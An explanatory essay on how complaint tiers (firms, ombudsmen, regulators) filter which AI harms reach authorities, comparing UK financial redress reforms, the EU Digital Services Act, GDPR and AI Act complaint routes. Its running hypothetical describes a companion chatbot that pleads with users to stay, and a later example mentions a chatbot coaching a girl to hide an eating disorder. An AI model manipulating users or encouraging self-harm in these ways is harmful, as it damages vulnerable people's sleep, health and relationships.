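# Complaint tiers and whether AI harms reach regulators

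## What complaint tiers are and how harms drop out between them

A complaint system usually has several tiers. The bottom tier is the organisation that caused the problem, such as a bank, a social media platform or a hospital. Above it there is often an independent body, such as an ombudsman, that decides individual disputes without a court. Regulators and courts come higher still. A regulator is a public authority that supervises firms and can investigate or penalise them, and some regulators also settle individual disputes. Many laws and services expect people to go through the tiers in order, starting with the firm and waiting for its answer, or for a deadline, before going further. This order affects which AI harms the authorities hear about and how soon.

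The same levels appear in the European Union's digital law. De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, sort the remedies in the laws on personal data (the GDPR), online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and AI (the AI Act) into internal complaints, supervision by an independent authority, and courts. They also warn that each new law adds its own routes, which leaves people less certain where to seek a remedy.

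Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, an app in which an AI system plays a friend or partner. On 1 March the company switches on a feature that makes the chatbot plead with users to stay whenever they try to end a conversation. Within a month the feature harms 10,000 people. They lose sleep and neglect their friends, and some who were already depressed get worse.

Mara, who is nineteen, is one of the 10,000. By the end of March she sleeps about four hours a night and blames her exams. In mid-April a friend shows her a post by another user with the same trouble, and she connects hers with the app. On 1 May she fills in the company's complaint form. The rules of this imaginary country give the company eight weeks to reply, and on 25 June, just before the deadline, it offers her a refund of one month's subscription. She turns it down. The country has no ombudsman for chatbots, so the next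 tier is the regulator, and her complaint reaches an official there on 1 July. By then the feature has run for four months. If it has kept harming people at the same rate, it has harmed 40,000.

### The rules between tiers

Several rules could have kept Mara from the regulator until the end of June. Under an exhaustion rule, the regulator refuses a complaint until the company has answered it or run out of time. Under a firm-first expectation, which is softer, the regulator may accept the complaint at once but normally sends the person back to the firm. Direct access is a right to complain to the regulator without first complaining to the firm, and it would have let Mara write in mid-April. For example, Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain directly to the national authorities that enforce the Act.

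Signposting means telling complainants that a higher tier exists and how to reach it. In Mara's case, it might be one line at the bottom of the company's letter. If the company had left that line out, she might well have taken the refund.

Exhaustion rules can apply between any two tiers, and courts have accepted them. In the 2017 *Puškár* case, which De Gregorio and Demková discuss, the EU's Court of Justice approved a Slovak law that made people take data protection breaches to the data protection authority before they could sue. The court accepted that the rule would spare national courts some work. But under EU law, national procedure must not make it practically impossible or excessively hard to use a right that EU law grants.

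### Redress and warning

Mara's complaint can lead to redress, meaning money, an apology or a change to her account. Separately, it can serve as a warning to somebody with power over the company that the feature is hurting people.

Writers on ombudsmen have drawn this distinction for decades. Kirkham, in a paper for an ombudsman conference in Wellington, writes that scholars' labels for it include "redress and control" and "fire-fighting and fire-watching". *Towards therapeutic complaint resolution* (Williams, Gill and Hirst, 2022) lists a further role, fire-prevention, in which the ombudsman steps in before any complaint arrives.

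Company complaint systems are also meant to do both jobs. The United Nations commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 29* gives them "two key functions": helping a business find patterns of harm, and remedying individual cases early. But under this scheme the business does the analysing, and whether a regulator sees the pattern depends on some further rule.

So a system can be good at redress and bad at warning. Imagine that the chatbot company answers every complaint within a day, refunds the user and turns the feature off on that user's account. Complainants go away satisfied, nobody writes to the regulator, and the feature stays on for everyone else. (The reverse can happen too: an official reads one complaint, orders the company to withdraw the feature, and Mara gets nothing.)

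There is some evidence that requiring people to complain to the firm first delays warnings about harms. In its discussion of lessons from the pandemic, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Art of the Ombudsman* describes a small minority of schemes, mostly in the United Kingdom, that had no power to open investigations on their own initiative. They had to wait while complaints went to front-line bodies, then work through the cases one by one before they could assess the overall problem. This account comes from ombudsmen, almost all of whom wanted that power, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

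The Ethics and Integrity Commission, the British government's standards watchdog, is reviewing how ombudsmen balance resolving individual complaints with spotting wider failures. A November 2026 update on its *Ombudsman Review* links the question to past scandals in which public bodies missed early signs, including Horizon, the faulty accounting software the Post Office relied on when prosecuting its own branch managers. Fergusson (2026), a member of the commission, writes in *Could public sector ombudsman services prevent systemic public sector failures?* that the schemes' work centres on whether a particular person has been failed, and asks whether they could use the same files to spot wider trouble. The Ombudsman Association (2026) supports giving public sector ombudsmen the power to start their own investigations. The Financial Ombudsman Service, in *Our response to the Ethics and Integrity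 Commission Ombudsman Review* (2026), begins from its founding purpose of resolving individual complaints quickly and with little formality. It could fully achieve that purpose and still give poor warning of wider problems.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most people in Mara's position never reach the complaint form. The law and society scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat gave the classic explanation in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), arguing that people have to build a dispute in three steps.

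- Naming: a person tells herself that an experience has injured her.
- Blaming: she holds some other person or organisation at fault, and believes that something might be done about it.
- Claiming: she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy.

A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects all or part of it. A delay that the claimant takes for resistance also counts as a rejection. The paper's main example is asbestos. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They could seek compensation only once they came to see the trouble as a condition with a cause.

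Felstiner and colleagues held that most of the loss happens early, before any institution is involved, and that naming may be the step that matters most. They offered a framework and no new data, and drew on other people's surveys for this claim. In an early reply, *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* (1981), Fitzgerald and Dickins objected that the stages are hard to tell apart and that researchers cannot hope to record many of the injuries that people never perceive. Mara's case supports the point about stages, because she named the harm and blamed the app in the same moment, when her friend showed her the post. The three steps are still useful as a list of points where a complaint can drop out.

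AI makes naming hard partly because people may not know that a system was involved. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI rules that include North Carolina's, identifies no legal instrument in effect that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have an AI-related error corrected.

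The other reason is that some harms are not visible to any one person. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and each of them saw only one ordinary rejection. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) starts from the problem that an injured person cannot easily tell whether the injury is an isolated incident or part of a pattern. Mara knows she is talking to an AI system, but she has no way to see that thousands of other users stopped sleeping in the same month.

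Blaming is hard because an AI product usually has several makers. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it on people or for them. If Mara's app runs on a model rented from another firm, she cannot know whether the pleading comes from the model or from the app's instructions to it. Someone kept up at night by a chatbot may also blame herself, since she could have put the phone down. Felstiner and colleagues, citing psychological research, note that people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to speak up if they do.

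*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of a public database of AI incidents, found no link between having an identifiable responsible party and better accountability. Many incidents at large technology companies drew few formal responses or none. The paper also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed in these incidents get more substantial responses than individual users do.

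Finally, claiming requires some hope of success. Williams and colleagues cite an older British survey on public services in which the main reason for not complaining, given by 52%, was that it would make no difference. Sometimes an organisation's response confirms that fear. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, an association vice-president publicly accused the user of lying, then later retracted the accusation.

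The 1981 article suggests that help at the later stages may go mostly to people who have already got through the early ones. A simpler form at the regulator doesn't help a user who thinks exams are keeping her awake. The article also suggests that publicity can do more. After a woman described on a Chicago television programme how she had won damages from the police over a strip search, hundreds of women rang the station with similar stories.

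A grievance also changes as it moves up the tiers. Some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to make it safer, but courts mostly award money, so the demand for safety turns into a demand for payment. Mara wanted the pleading to stop. In its letter, the company turned her complaint into a dispute over a month's subscription. If the complaint reaches the regulator in that form, the regulator won't be warned about the pleading.

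### The arithmetic of dropping out

Kritzer, building on the 1981 article, describes lawsuits as developing through stages with barriers between them. Put a pass rate on each barrier (the share of cases that go on to the next step) and the whole process becomes a multiplication:

harms reaching the regulator = people harmed × share who notice × share who complain to the firm × share who persist after its answer

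For the chatbot, suppose that half of the people harmed notice, that a fifth of those complain to the company, and that a tenth of those persist after its answer:

10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100

So the regulator hears from one harmed person in a hundred. These rates are illustrative and don't come from a survey, and real rates differ between services and kinds of harm. The formula also leaves out news reports, doctors, parents and other ways a regulator might learn of the feature.

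Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. If everyone noticed the harm, the regulator would get 200 complaints. If everyone who complained to the company persisted, it would get 1,000. Direct access replaces the last two shares with one, the share of people who notice the harm and write straight to the regulator. In this example the last two shares multiply to 0.02, so direct access would bring in more complaints only if more than 2% of the people who notice the harm wrote to the regulator unprompted, though the complaints would arrive sooner either way.

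Some of the 900 people who complain only to the company stop there because it fixed their problem, which is a success for redress. But the regulator doesn't hear from any of the 900, so their complaints give it no warning.

The share of harmed people who notice the harm is the hardest to measure, for the reason Fitzgerald and Dickins gave. Felstiner and colleagues suggest comparing the number who notice with the number expected to be harmed. If doctors know that a given dose of radiation causes cancer in 30% of the people exposed, and 10% of an exposed group know they have it, then about a third of those with cancer have noticed. This method needs an independent estimate of the expected harm, which is unlikely to exist for a new chatbot feature.

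### Who is left at the end

How many complaints reach the regulator matters less than whether the survivors resemble the rest. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people suffered severely and the other 9,000 mildly, and that both groups notice and complain at the rates above. That leaves 900 mild and 100 severe cases with the company. Let a tenth of the mild cases persist, as before, and vary only the severe ones:

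| Share of severe cases that persist | Mild cases at the regulator | Severe cases at the regulator | Severe cases as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as mild) | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 50 | 36% |

In the first row, the complaints that reach the regulator roughly reflect the share of harms that are severe. In the second, an official would reasonably conclude that the feature is a nuisance, although it has seriously harmed 1,000 people. The third row overstates the severe share, which is the safer error if the regulator's job is to find serious harm. Either distortion is plausible. People with severe injuries have more reason to persist, but someone who is depressed and barely sleeping may have the least energy for a second round of forms.

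A regulator can therefore learn about harm from a small number of complaints if it knows how they were filtered. If everyone harmed had the same one in a hundred chance of their complaint reaching the regulator, 100 complaints would suggest that 10,000 people had been harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* sets out conditions on reporting behaviour under which reports can be used to infer true rates of harm. Tested on vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions, its method correctly identified the groups that suffered disproportionate harm, and needed comparatively few reports to do so. A regulator cannot easily check whether the conditions hold, because it sees only the complaints that reach it and not how the others dropped out.

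There are three main views on how to arrange the tiers. The firm-first view is that people should complain to the company before anyone else, because it can fix most problems quickly and higher tiers have limited capacity. The straight-to-the-regulator view is that people should be able to report a harm directly to a public authority, because delay and discouragement at the firm keep authorities from learning about serious cases. The self-reporting view is that companies should be required to report serious harms to the authorities, because companies can often see what no single user can.

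## The case for complaining to the firm first

In British financial services, customers already complain to the bank or insurer first, and can usually go to the Financial Ombudsman Service only afterwards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, writes the rules on how they handle complaints. In 2026 the Treasury, the FCA and the ombudsman all published plans to reform this system. All three still want customers to complain to the firm first, and want firms to settle more complaints themselves.

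### Why start with the firm

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to assess storm damage from photographs. The system mistakes a shadow for old wear, and the insurer refuses Owen's claim for his roof. The insurer already holds his photographs, his policy and the system's output. If Owen complains, an employee can look at the pictures and approve the payment the same afternoon, whereas an outside body would first have to ask for the file, which takes time. *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), an August policy statement from the Financial Ombudsman Service, reports that complaints take over three weeks longer on average to reach a first assessment when key information arrives late or the service's staff have to chase it.

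The insurer can also correct the fault for everyone. If twenty customers complain about shadows, its complaints team can have the system fixed, while the ombudsman would decide twenty separate cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How to settle complaints*, a guide for firms, says good complaint handling can repair the relationship with a customer and build confidence in financial services. The FCA's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), a joint consultation paper with the ombudsman, counts it as a success if firms find problems early and compensate people so that they never need the ombudsman.

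This part of the argument is weaker if the insurer rents the AI system from another company. The insurer then has Owen's file but may have no explanation of the output, and it can't correct the software itself. It is still better placed than Owen, who has no contract with the supplier and may not know the supplier exists.

Even some critics of the British rules accept that consumers should complain to the firm first. In *Justice delayed*, a report for the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, Barnes and Sitharanjan (2019) criticise how long firms get to answer, but they write that complaining to the provider first "makes sense and is in everyone's interest", because it can settle the matter before too much trust has broken down.

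The other argument is about capacity. When the Financial Ombudsman Service and the FCA announced the reforms, they said that firms resolve most complaints, but that "high volumes of complaints on specific or novel issues can jam the system". HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) likewise treats speed and simplicity as the point of having an ombudsman.

In a hypothetical example, 50,000 customers complain about one AI system in the same week, and the ombudsman can decide 1,000 cases a week. If all of them go straight to the ombudsman, the last one waits 50 weeks. If firms first get eight weeks to answer, and a tenth of the customers then go on to the ombudsman, it clears those 5,000 cases in five weeks and nobody waits more than 13 weeks. In this example, the firm-first rule shortens the longest wait as long as fewer than 84% of customers go on to the ombudsman,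 since 8 + 50 × 0.84 = 50.

A customer who gives up shortens the queue as much as one the firm satisfies, so a short queue is poor evidence that firms are treating people well. The benefit also depends on there being a queue. If only 20 people complain, the ombudsman could start on all of them in the first week, and the eight weeks only delay people the firm doesn't satisfy. The first 20 complaints about a new fault are the most useful as a warning, so the capacity argument is good when many people complain about a known problem, but much weaker for the first reports of an unknown one.

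### From complaint to binding decision in British finance

Owen complains to his insurer on 1 March. Under the FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, the insurer must promptly acknowledge the complaint in writing, promise an answer within eight weeks, and keep him informed. If the insurer settles the complaint within three business days, it can send a shorter closing letter. Complaints about payment services and electronic money have a shorter limit of 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances.

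Otherwise the insurer must send Owen a "final response" by 26 April that accepts the complaint and offers redress where appropriate, offers redress without accepting the complaint, or rejects the complaint with reasons. It must also enclose the ombudsman's leaflet, give the ombudsman's web address and tell him that he can now take the complaint there. FCA guidance asks firms to put this information prominently in the text. If the insurer needs longer than eight weeks, it must explain why, say when it expects to finish, and tell Owen that he can go to the ombudsman without waiting. The FCA expects firms to deal with almost all complaints within eight weeks.

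The FCA's exhaustion rule, *Was the complaint referred to the Financial Ombudsman Service in time?*, lets the ombudsman consider Owen's complaint only once the insurer has sent its final response or the eight weeks have run out. Owen can skip the wait only if the insurer consents, and the ombudsman must first warn him that the insurer may resolve the complaint faster.

If the insurer rejects Owen's complaint on 20 April, he has six months, until 20 October, to go to the ombudsman. This deadline applies only if the insurer sends a proper final response that mentions the ombudsman, which gives insurers a reason to tell customers they can go there. Owen must also complain within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when he knew or should have known that he had cause to. The ombudsman can excuse lateness in exceptional circumstances, such as incapacity.

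The ombudsman then decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the decision binds both sides if Owen accepts it, and if he rejects it he can still sue. Neither side can appeal. Several firms and trade bodies asked for an appeal route during the Treasury's review, but the Treasury refused, saying that appeals would conflict with a quick and cheap service. Owen pays nothing, because firms fund the service through a levy and case fees.

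The British arrangement is a fairly demanding version of the firm-first view. The insurer responds to a complaint first, but it can make the customer wait only for a known time, and it can't overrule the ombudsman's decision afterwards.

### The 2026 reforms

In a March 2026 press release, *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution*, the Treasury said the ombudsman had acted as a quasi-regulator in "a small but significant minority of cases". The Treasury wants the ombudsman to go back to settling individual disputes and the FCA to set the standards. The ombudsman could make some of the changes itself, but others need an Act of Parliament.

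Under rules in force since 1 October 2026, the ombudsman may dismiss a complaint without deciding it if, for example, a regulator or the police are already dealing with the matter, or a court would be a better place for it. It may also dismiss a complaint if the firm has already reviewed the matter under the regulator's standards. That ground excludes reviews that firms launch and run themselves, so Owen's insurer couldn't keep him from the ombudsman by re-examining its own storm claims.

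Another ground covers complainants who have suffered no financial loss and no material distress or inconvenience. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that under the final wording, this ground does not apply if there is any financial loss, however small. It therefore can't be used to exclude complaints about small losses to many people, which matters for AI systems that make the same minor error thousands of times.

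All these powers are discretionary. Some firms wanted certain grounds to be compulsory, and the ombudsman refused. It says it uses such powers sparingly. In 2024/25 it resolved over 225,000 complaints and dismissed just over 1,000, or less than half a percent. That figure predates the new grounds, so it is only a rough guide to what will happen under them. The ombudsman has promised a report after the first year.

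Consumer groups worried most about whose complaints would be dismissed. One ground lets the ombudsman dismiss a complaint because the complainant has behaved abusively, vexatiously or unreasonably. In 2024/25 the service issued 134 final warnings about behaviour, and just under half concerned complainants it had identified as vulnerable. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the people who find it hardest to behave well in a complaint process may also have some of the most serious problems. The service says it will dismiss such cases only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to moderate their behaviour or appoint a representative.

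A second change, the registration stage, could affect far more people. After the firm's final response and before an investigation begins, staff at the Financial Ombudsman Service will check that the complaint is within the service's remit and has the core information needed to start. At present over 20% of cases move back from investigation to an earlier stage, and in around 500 cases a year the service asks for more information at least ten times before it reaches an initial view. The service says the new stage will change when people provide information but won't raise the standard of evidence.

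The checkpoint could lead more people to drop out. More than 10% of the cases resolved in 2024/25, or over 22,500, ended because the complainant withdrew or abandoned them before a first assessment. That is already more than twenty times the number of cases dismissed. Clearer requests at the start might reduce this number. But in a YouGov survey that the service cites, around a quarter of respondents said that being asked for information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint. People often mispredict their own behaviour, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, if the checkpoint led people to drop even one complaint in twenty, that would be about 11,000 a year.

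Support for the stage was broad but conditional. In the first consultation 81% of responses favoured it, and in the second 75% did. Consumer groups asked for help for people who struggle with forms. Claims management companies, which bring complaints on customers' behalf for a fee, generally opposed the stage. They have a commercial interest in easy access and firms have one in a filter, so neither side's position is strong evidence for or against it. The service planned to start pilots in October 2026 with fraud and scam cases, and HSF Kramer doesn't expect formal rules before April 2027.

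Only Parliament can introduce the ten-year limit. A complaint can now still be valid if the customer makes it within three years of discovering the problem, however long ago the event was. Suppose a lender's scoring software overcharged a borrower in 2015 and she finds out in 2027. She can complain until 2030 under the present rule, but an absolute limit of ten years from the event would have expired in 2025, before she knew about the overcharge.

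The Treasury argues that a quick service is poorly suited to old cases, which tend to be complex and may lack records. In its consultation, some firms said a ten-year limit was too long, while some consumer representatives opposed any absolute limit. Lord Sikka objected in the House of Lords debate on the bill that people can currently complain at any time, provided they do so within three years of becoming aware of the problem, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*. The Treasury would let the FCA make exceptions for products such as pensions, where problems take long to surface. But it plans to define exceptions by product, and harm from an automated decision can stay hidden in any product because the customer sees only the decision.

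The limit is in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was still in committee in the House of Commons in late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page. Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* describes it as largely an enabling bill that leaves much of the substance to later rules, so the list of exceptions will come after the Act.

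The bill would also change how the ombudsman judges firms. If a firm has met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, the ombudsman would have to find that it acted fairly and reasonably on that point. Where no FCA rule covers the conduct, the ombudsman would keep its present discretion. Some consumer groups feared that the change would stop the ombudsman from tailoring decisions to individual cases. A firm using AI in a new way could be found to have acted fairly because it followed rules written without AI in mind. Where there are no rules, the ombudsman could be the first body to decide what is fair.

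Finally, the bill extends the firm-first principle to complaints that have already reached the ombudsman. When a problem affects very many customers, the FCA could tell firms and the ombudsman to pause complaints while it investigates. If it then set up a compensation scheme, it could have unresolved ombudsman cases covered by the scheme sent back to the firms, as the law firm MFMac (2026) explains. Customers could still complain to the ombudsman that a firm had not followed the scheme. Sending cases back rests on the capacity argument alone, and it is sensible because by then the regulator already knows about the problem and has decided what firms owe.

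### Appeals against online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a looser approach. Suppose Lena, a potter in Lisbon, sells her work through a social media account, and the platform suspends it after an automated filter mistakes a photograph of a vase for nudity. Article 17 requires the platform to give her its reasons and tell her whether it used automated means. She then knows that something happened and who did it, which makes naming and blaming easier.

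Article 20 then gives her at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and it can't leave the decision entirely to automated systems. If her complaint gives it sufficient grounds, it must reverse the suspension without undue delay. Whatever it decides, it must give her its reasons and tell her about the next tier. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the platform to complete these steps, a notable gap compared with the British eight weeks.

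The next tier is a dispute settlement body, a private organisation that a national authority has certified as independent and expert. Article 21 lets Lena pick any certified body. She can bring it a complaint that the platform has failed to resolve, but the article lists such complaints as only one kind among others, and the preamble to the Act says that people should be able to choose between the internal complaint, the outside body and the courts. The platform must provide a complaint system, but Lena doesn't have to use it, so the Act is only a mild example of the firm-first view and demands less of the complainant than the British rules do.

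The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in very complex disputes. Lena pays either nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to repay what the platform spent, unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a settlement on it. If the platform ignores the result, Lena's remaining option is usually to go to court, which she could have done at any stage.

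| | Financial Ombudsman Service | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the person complain to the firm first? | Yes, unless the firm agrees to skip the wait | No |
| Time the firm has to answer | Eight weeks for most complaints | No fixed limit |
| Who pays for the outside decision? | Firms, through a levy and case fees | The platform if the user wins; a user pays a nominal fee at most |
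| Does the outside decision bind the firm? | Yes, if the complainant accepts it | No |

The first two rows address the same problem. If users had to complain to the platform first and it had no deadline, it could delay a user's complaint forever by failing to reply. The EU avoids this by letting users go elsewhere from the start, and Britain by setting a date from which they may do so. Both methods work on paper, but the British one is easier for a complainant to understand because she can count the days, whereas Lena, under the EU rule, has to know that she was free to go elsewhere from the start.

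The last row shows a weakness of the EU model. An insurer that expects to lose in front of the ombudsman has a reason to settle with Owen early, because it would have to comply with the decision. A platform that expects to lose in front of a dispute settlement body has less reason to settle, because it can decline to comply. It still has some reason, since it has to pay the fees and may prefer to avoid the embarrassment.

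Article 20 is also narrow. It covers decisions about content and accounts, such as removing a post, limiting its visibility, suspending a user or cutting off payments. Lena's suspension is covered. But if the platform's recommendation system kept showing her son videos about extreme dieting, she would have no decision to appeal unless she reported a particular video and disputed the platform's answer. Yet this harm is closer to Mara's than a wrongly removed photograph is.

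### Stricter versions

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review some of its content decisions. The Board's charter requires users to exhaust Meta's own appeals before applying. The Board then chooses which cases to hear, and takes very few. An ordinary user with a wrongly removed post is much less likely to get a hearing there than from either the British ombudsman or a European dispute settlement body.

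When the Board takes a case, its decision on the individual post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can decline. The Board looks for cases that raise wider questions, so it is a poor source of redress for most people but may be a better source of warning than its small caseload suggests. Those warnings go to Meta and the public, and no regulator has to act on them. Meta also set up and funded the trust that pays for the Board. That doesn't make the Board's decisions biased, but it has only the powers Meta agreed to.

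Section 13 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires people to exhaust a company's own grievance process before approaching the Data Protection Board of India, a public authority. The rules made under the Act in November 2025 let companies take up to 90 days to respond, more than a month longer than the British limit. They also gave companies eighteen months before these duties took effect. The Act also forbids false or frivolous complaints, with a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees, which could deter someone who is unsure whether the company has broken the law.

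The Indian rule is harder to defend than the British one. Much of the case for going to the firm first is that people get money or a correction sooner. That makes sense when the alternative is an ombudsman, who would provide the same thing more slowly. The Indian Board's main power is to penalise companies, and the penalties go to the state, so a person who approaches it is mostly asking it to act against the company. Making her wait up to 90 days may get her a correction, but it also delays the Board in learning of a possible breach. The capacity argument remains, and it is a fair one for a new authority in a country of more than a billion people. The Board can also learn of problems from companies' own notices of data breaches and from government references, so the rule restricts only one of the ways it learns of them.

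### The firm as its own judge

When people must complain to the firm first, the organisation that might have to pay makes the first decision on the complaint. It decides how quickly to look into the problem, how to describe it and what to offer. It also knows that many people won't take the complaint further, whatever it writes.

Time is the most obvious of these advantages. Barnes and Sitharanjan found no obvious reason for the eight-week period, which ombudsman schemes seem to have copied from one another. One person told them about an energy company that took excessive direct debit payments for two months while the customer waited to be allowed to go to the ombudsman. In the YouGov survey they commissioned, 89% of 2,069 adults thought a bank or energy company should have 28 days at most, and half thought 14 days or fewer.

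This is decent evidence that the public finds eight weeks too long, and weaker evidence about what the limit should be. The survey asked a general sample to imagine a complaint, but didn't ask them to weigh a shorter limit against worse answers or a busier ombudsman. A better argument for a shorter limit is that payment firms have had to answer within 15 business days since January 2018. The report says its authors saw no disastrous consequences for firms, although they didn't measure any. Seven years after the report, the eight-week limit still applies to most complaints.

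The firm's framing of a complaint is less visible and may matter more for AI harms. The firm's final response should summarise the complaint, and the Financial Ombudsman Service normally starts its own work from that letter. If Owen wrote that "the computer got it wrong" and the insurer summarised this as a disagreement about the age of his roof, the ombudsman would start with the roof's age. Ombudsmen can look past the firm's version, and the August policy statement mentions doing so when a complaint falls under a compensation scheme. But someone has to suspect that the summary left something out, and Owen may never have learned that an AI system made the assessment.

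Defenders reply that the rules limit what a self-interested firm can do. The deadline caps the delay. The duty to signpost requires even a firm that rejects every complaint to tell people where to go next. The FCA can judge a firm on the quality of its answers as well as their speed. And because firms pay for cases that reach the ombudsman, refusing a £200 claim may cost an insurer more than paying it.

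There is some sign that this works on individual firms. One respondent to the 2019 survey threatened a building society with the ombudsman and got a solution at once, and another's bank resolved a dispute of more than a year soon after learning that the customer had gone to the ombudsman. Both stories come from 148 comments in a report that was campaigning for easier access, so they don't show how common this is. They also give a reason to doubt the case for complaining to the firm first, since a firm that gives in only when the ombudsman appears could have fixed the problem earlier and chose not to.

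The reply probably holds up best for cases like Owen's, where the customer knows he has lost something and wants it back. It is weaker when the firm profits from the thing people complain about. Suppose Mara's country sets up a chatbot ombudsman and charges the company £500 for each case, and the pleading feature brings in an extra £200,000 a month and draws 1,000 complaints. The company offers every complainant a £10 refund, which costs at most £10,000, and 100 of them go on to the ombudsman, which costs £50,000 in fees. Leaving aside any compensation the ombudsman awards, the company is still at least £140,000 a month better off with the feature.

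At these prices, the fees would exceed the profit only if more than 380 of the 1,000 complainants went on to the ombudsman, nearly four times as many as in the example. A company in this position could meet every deadline, enclose every leaflet and pay every fee, and still have no financial reason to switch the feature off.

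## The case for going straight to the regulator

A regulator could make the chatbot company switch the feature off, but it has to learn about the feature first. Supporters of direct access want the people harmed to be able to tell the regulator themselves.

Their main argument is that complaints can warn a regulator of problems that no single company would notice. Suppose five insurers rent the software that misjudged Owen's roof, and each receives four complaints about it in a month. An insurer that handles thousands of claims will probably treat four complaints as ordinary mistakes. A regulator that received all twenty could ask the insurers which software they used and find that it was the same. EU lawmakers accept the point in principle. The preamble to a 2025 regulation on data protection procedure, in the Council of the European Union's text, calls complaints "an essential source of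 information for detecting infringements". The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* likewise calls individuals' complaints essential to enforcing that Act.

A company that answers complaints first can also shape what the regulator sees. Suppose ten people complain to a chatbot company, two because they ended up in hospital and eight because they lost sleep. The company pays the two who were in hospital £5,000 each and offers the others nothing. If only three of the others then go to the regulator, it receives three complaints about lost sleep and none about hospital stays. The company has broken no complaint-handling rule, and it has treated the worst-hit people generously.

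Some people also can't safely or sensibly start with the company. A warehouse worker who thinks her employer's scheduling software penalizes workers for taking sick leave may fear losing her job if she complains to her manager. A father who finds a chatbot coaching his daughter to hide an eating disorder needs someone to act this week and can't wait out an eight-week deadline. But direct access helps these two only if the regulator can keep the worker's name from her employer and quickly identify the father's complaint as urgent.

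### Data protection complaints in the European Union

Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people complain to a data protection authority if they believe an organisation has handled their personal data unlawfully. They can go to the authority where they live or work, or where the breach happened, and in most cases they don't have to complain to the organisation first. If Mara lived in Lisbon and suspected that the app used her messages about depression to time its pleas, she could write to the Portuguese authority the same day.

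The authority would then have to investigate as far as is appropriate, keep her informed, tell her the outcome and tell her that she can challenge it in court. If she hears nothing for three months, she can take the authority itself to court under Article 78. She can't insist on a particular penalty, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority need not use its corrective powers every time it finds a breach.

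Authorities have struggled most with companies that operate in several countries. In those cases, the authority where the company has its main EU base leads the investigation and consults the others, and critics blame this arrangement for long delays, according to *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson. Regulation 2025/2518 is meant to shorten the delays, but it applies only to cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

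Suppose Mara complains on 15 April 2027 about a company based in Ireland. The Portuguese authority can reject her complaint within two weeks if it lacks basic information, such as her contact details or a description of the alleged breach, but it can't require any other information. It has six weeks, until 27 May, to pass the complaint to Ireland. If the Irish authority confirms at once that it is in charge, it must send the other authorities a draft decision within 15 months, by late August 2028. It can take up to 12 months longer if the case is exceptionally complex. If the case is simple enough for a lighter procedure, it has only 12 months in total. A decision remains valid even if the authority misses these deadlines, so they put pressure on authorities but don't guarantee Mara a decision on time. Sixteen months is a long time to wait for action on a feature that is harming people now,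 although the authority could use its other powers sooner.

The only people who can't go straight to the regulator are those exercising their own data rights, such as the right to see or delete their data. They must ask the company first. This exception gives little support to the firm-first view, since a company can't refuse a request that nobody has made.

The regulation introduces early resolution for the same group of complaints. If the authority has evidence that the company has put the matter right, it can treat the complaint as settled unless the complainant objects within four weeks. Suppose a company ignores 300 people who ask it to delete their data, then deletes each person's data only when the authority writes to it. The authority may close all 300 complaints, but it still has them on file and can still investigate the company.

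### The AI Act's complaint form

Article 85 of the EU AI Act gives broader access than Article 77 does. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, it lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The complainant need not be a victim, so Mara's friend or a researcher who had tested the app could complain. The Act requires no earlier step, and complaining leaves a person's other legal remedies intact, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* page sets out.

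But the authority owes the complainant much less. Complaints "shall be taken into account" in its surveillance work, and it sets its own procedures for handling them. Article 85 gives Mara no right to progress reports, a decision or reasons, and it has no equivalent of the GDPR's three-month rule. Complaining under it is therefore more a way to warn the authority than to get redress. Because the authority owes each complainant so little, it can accept a great many complaints, but Mara would have no way of telling whether anyone had read hers.

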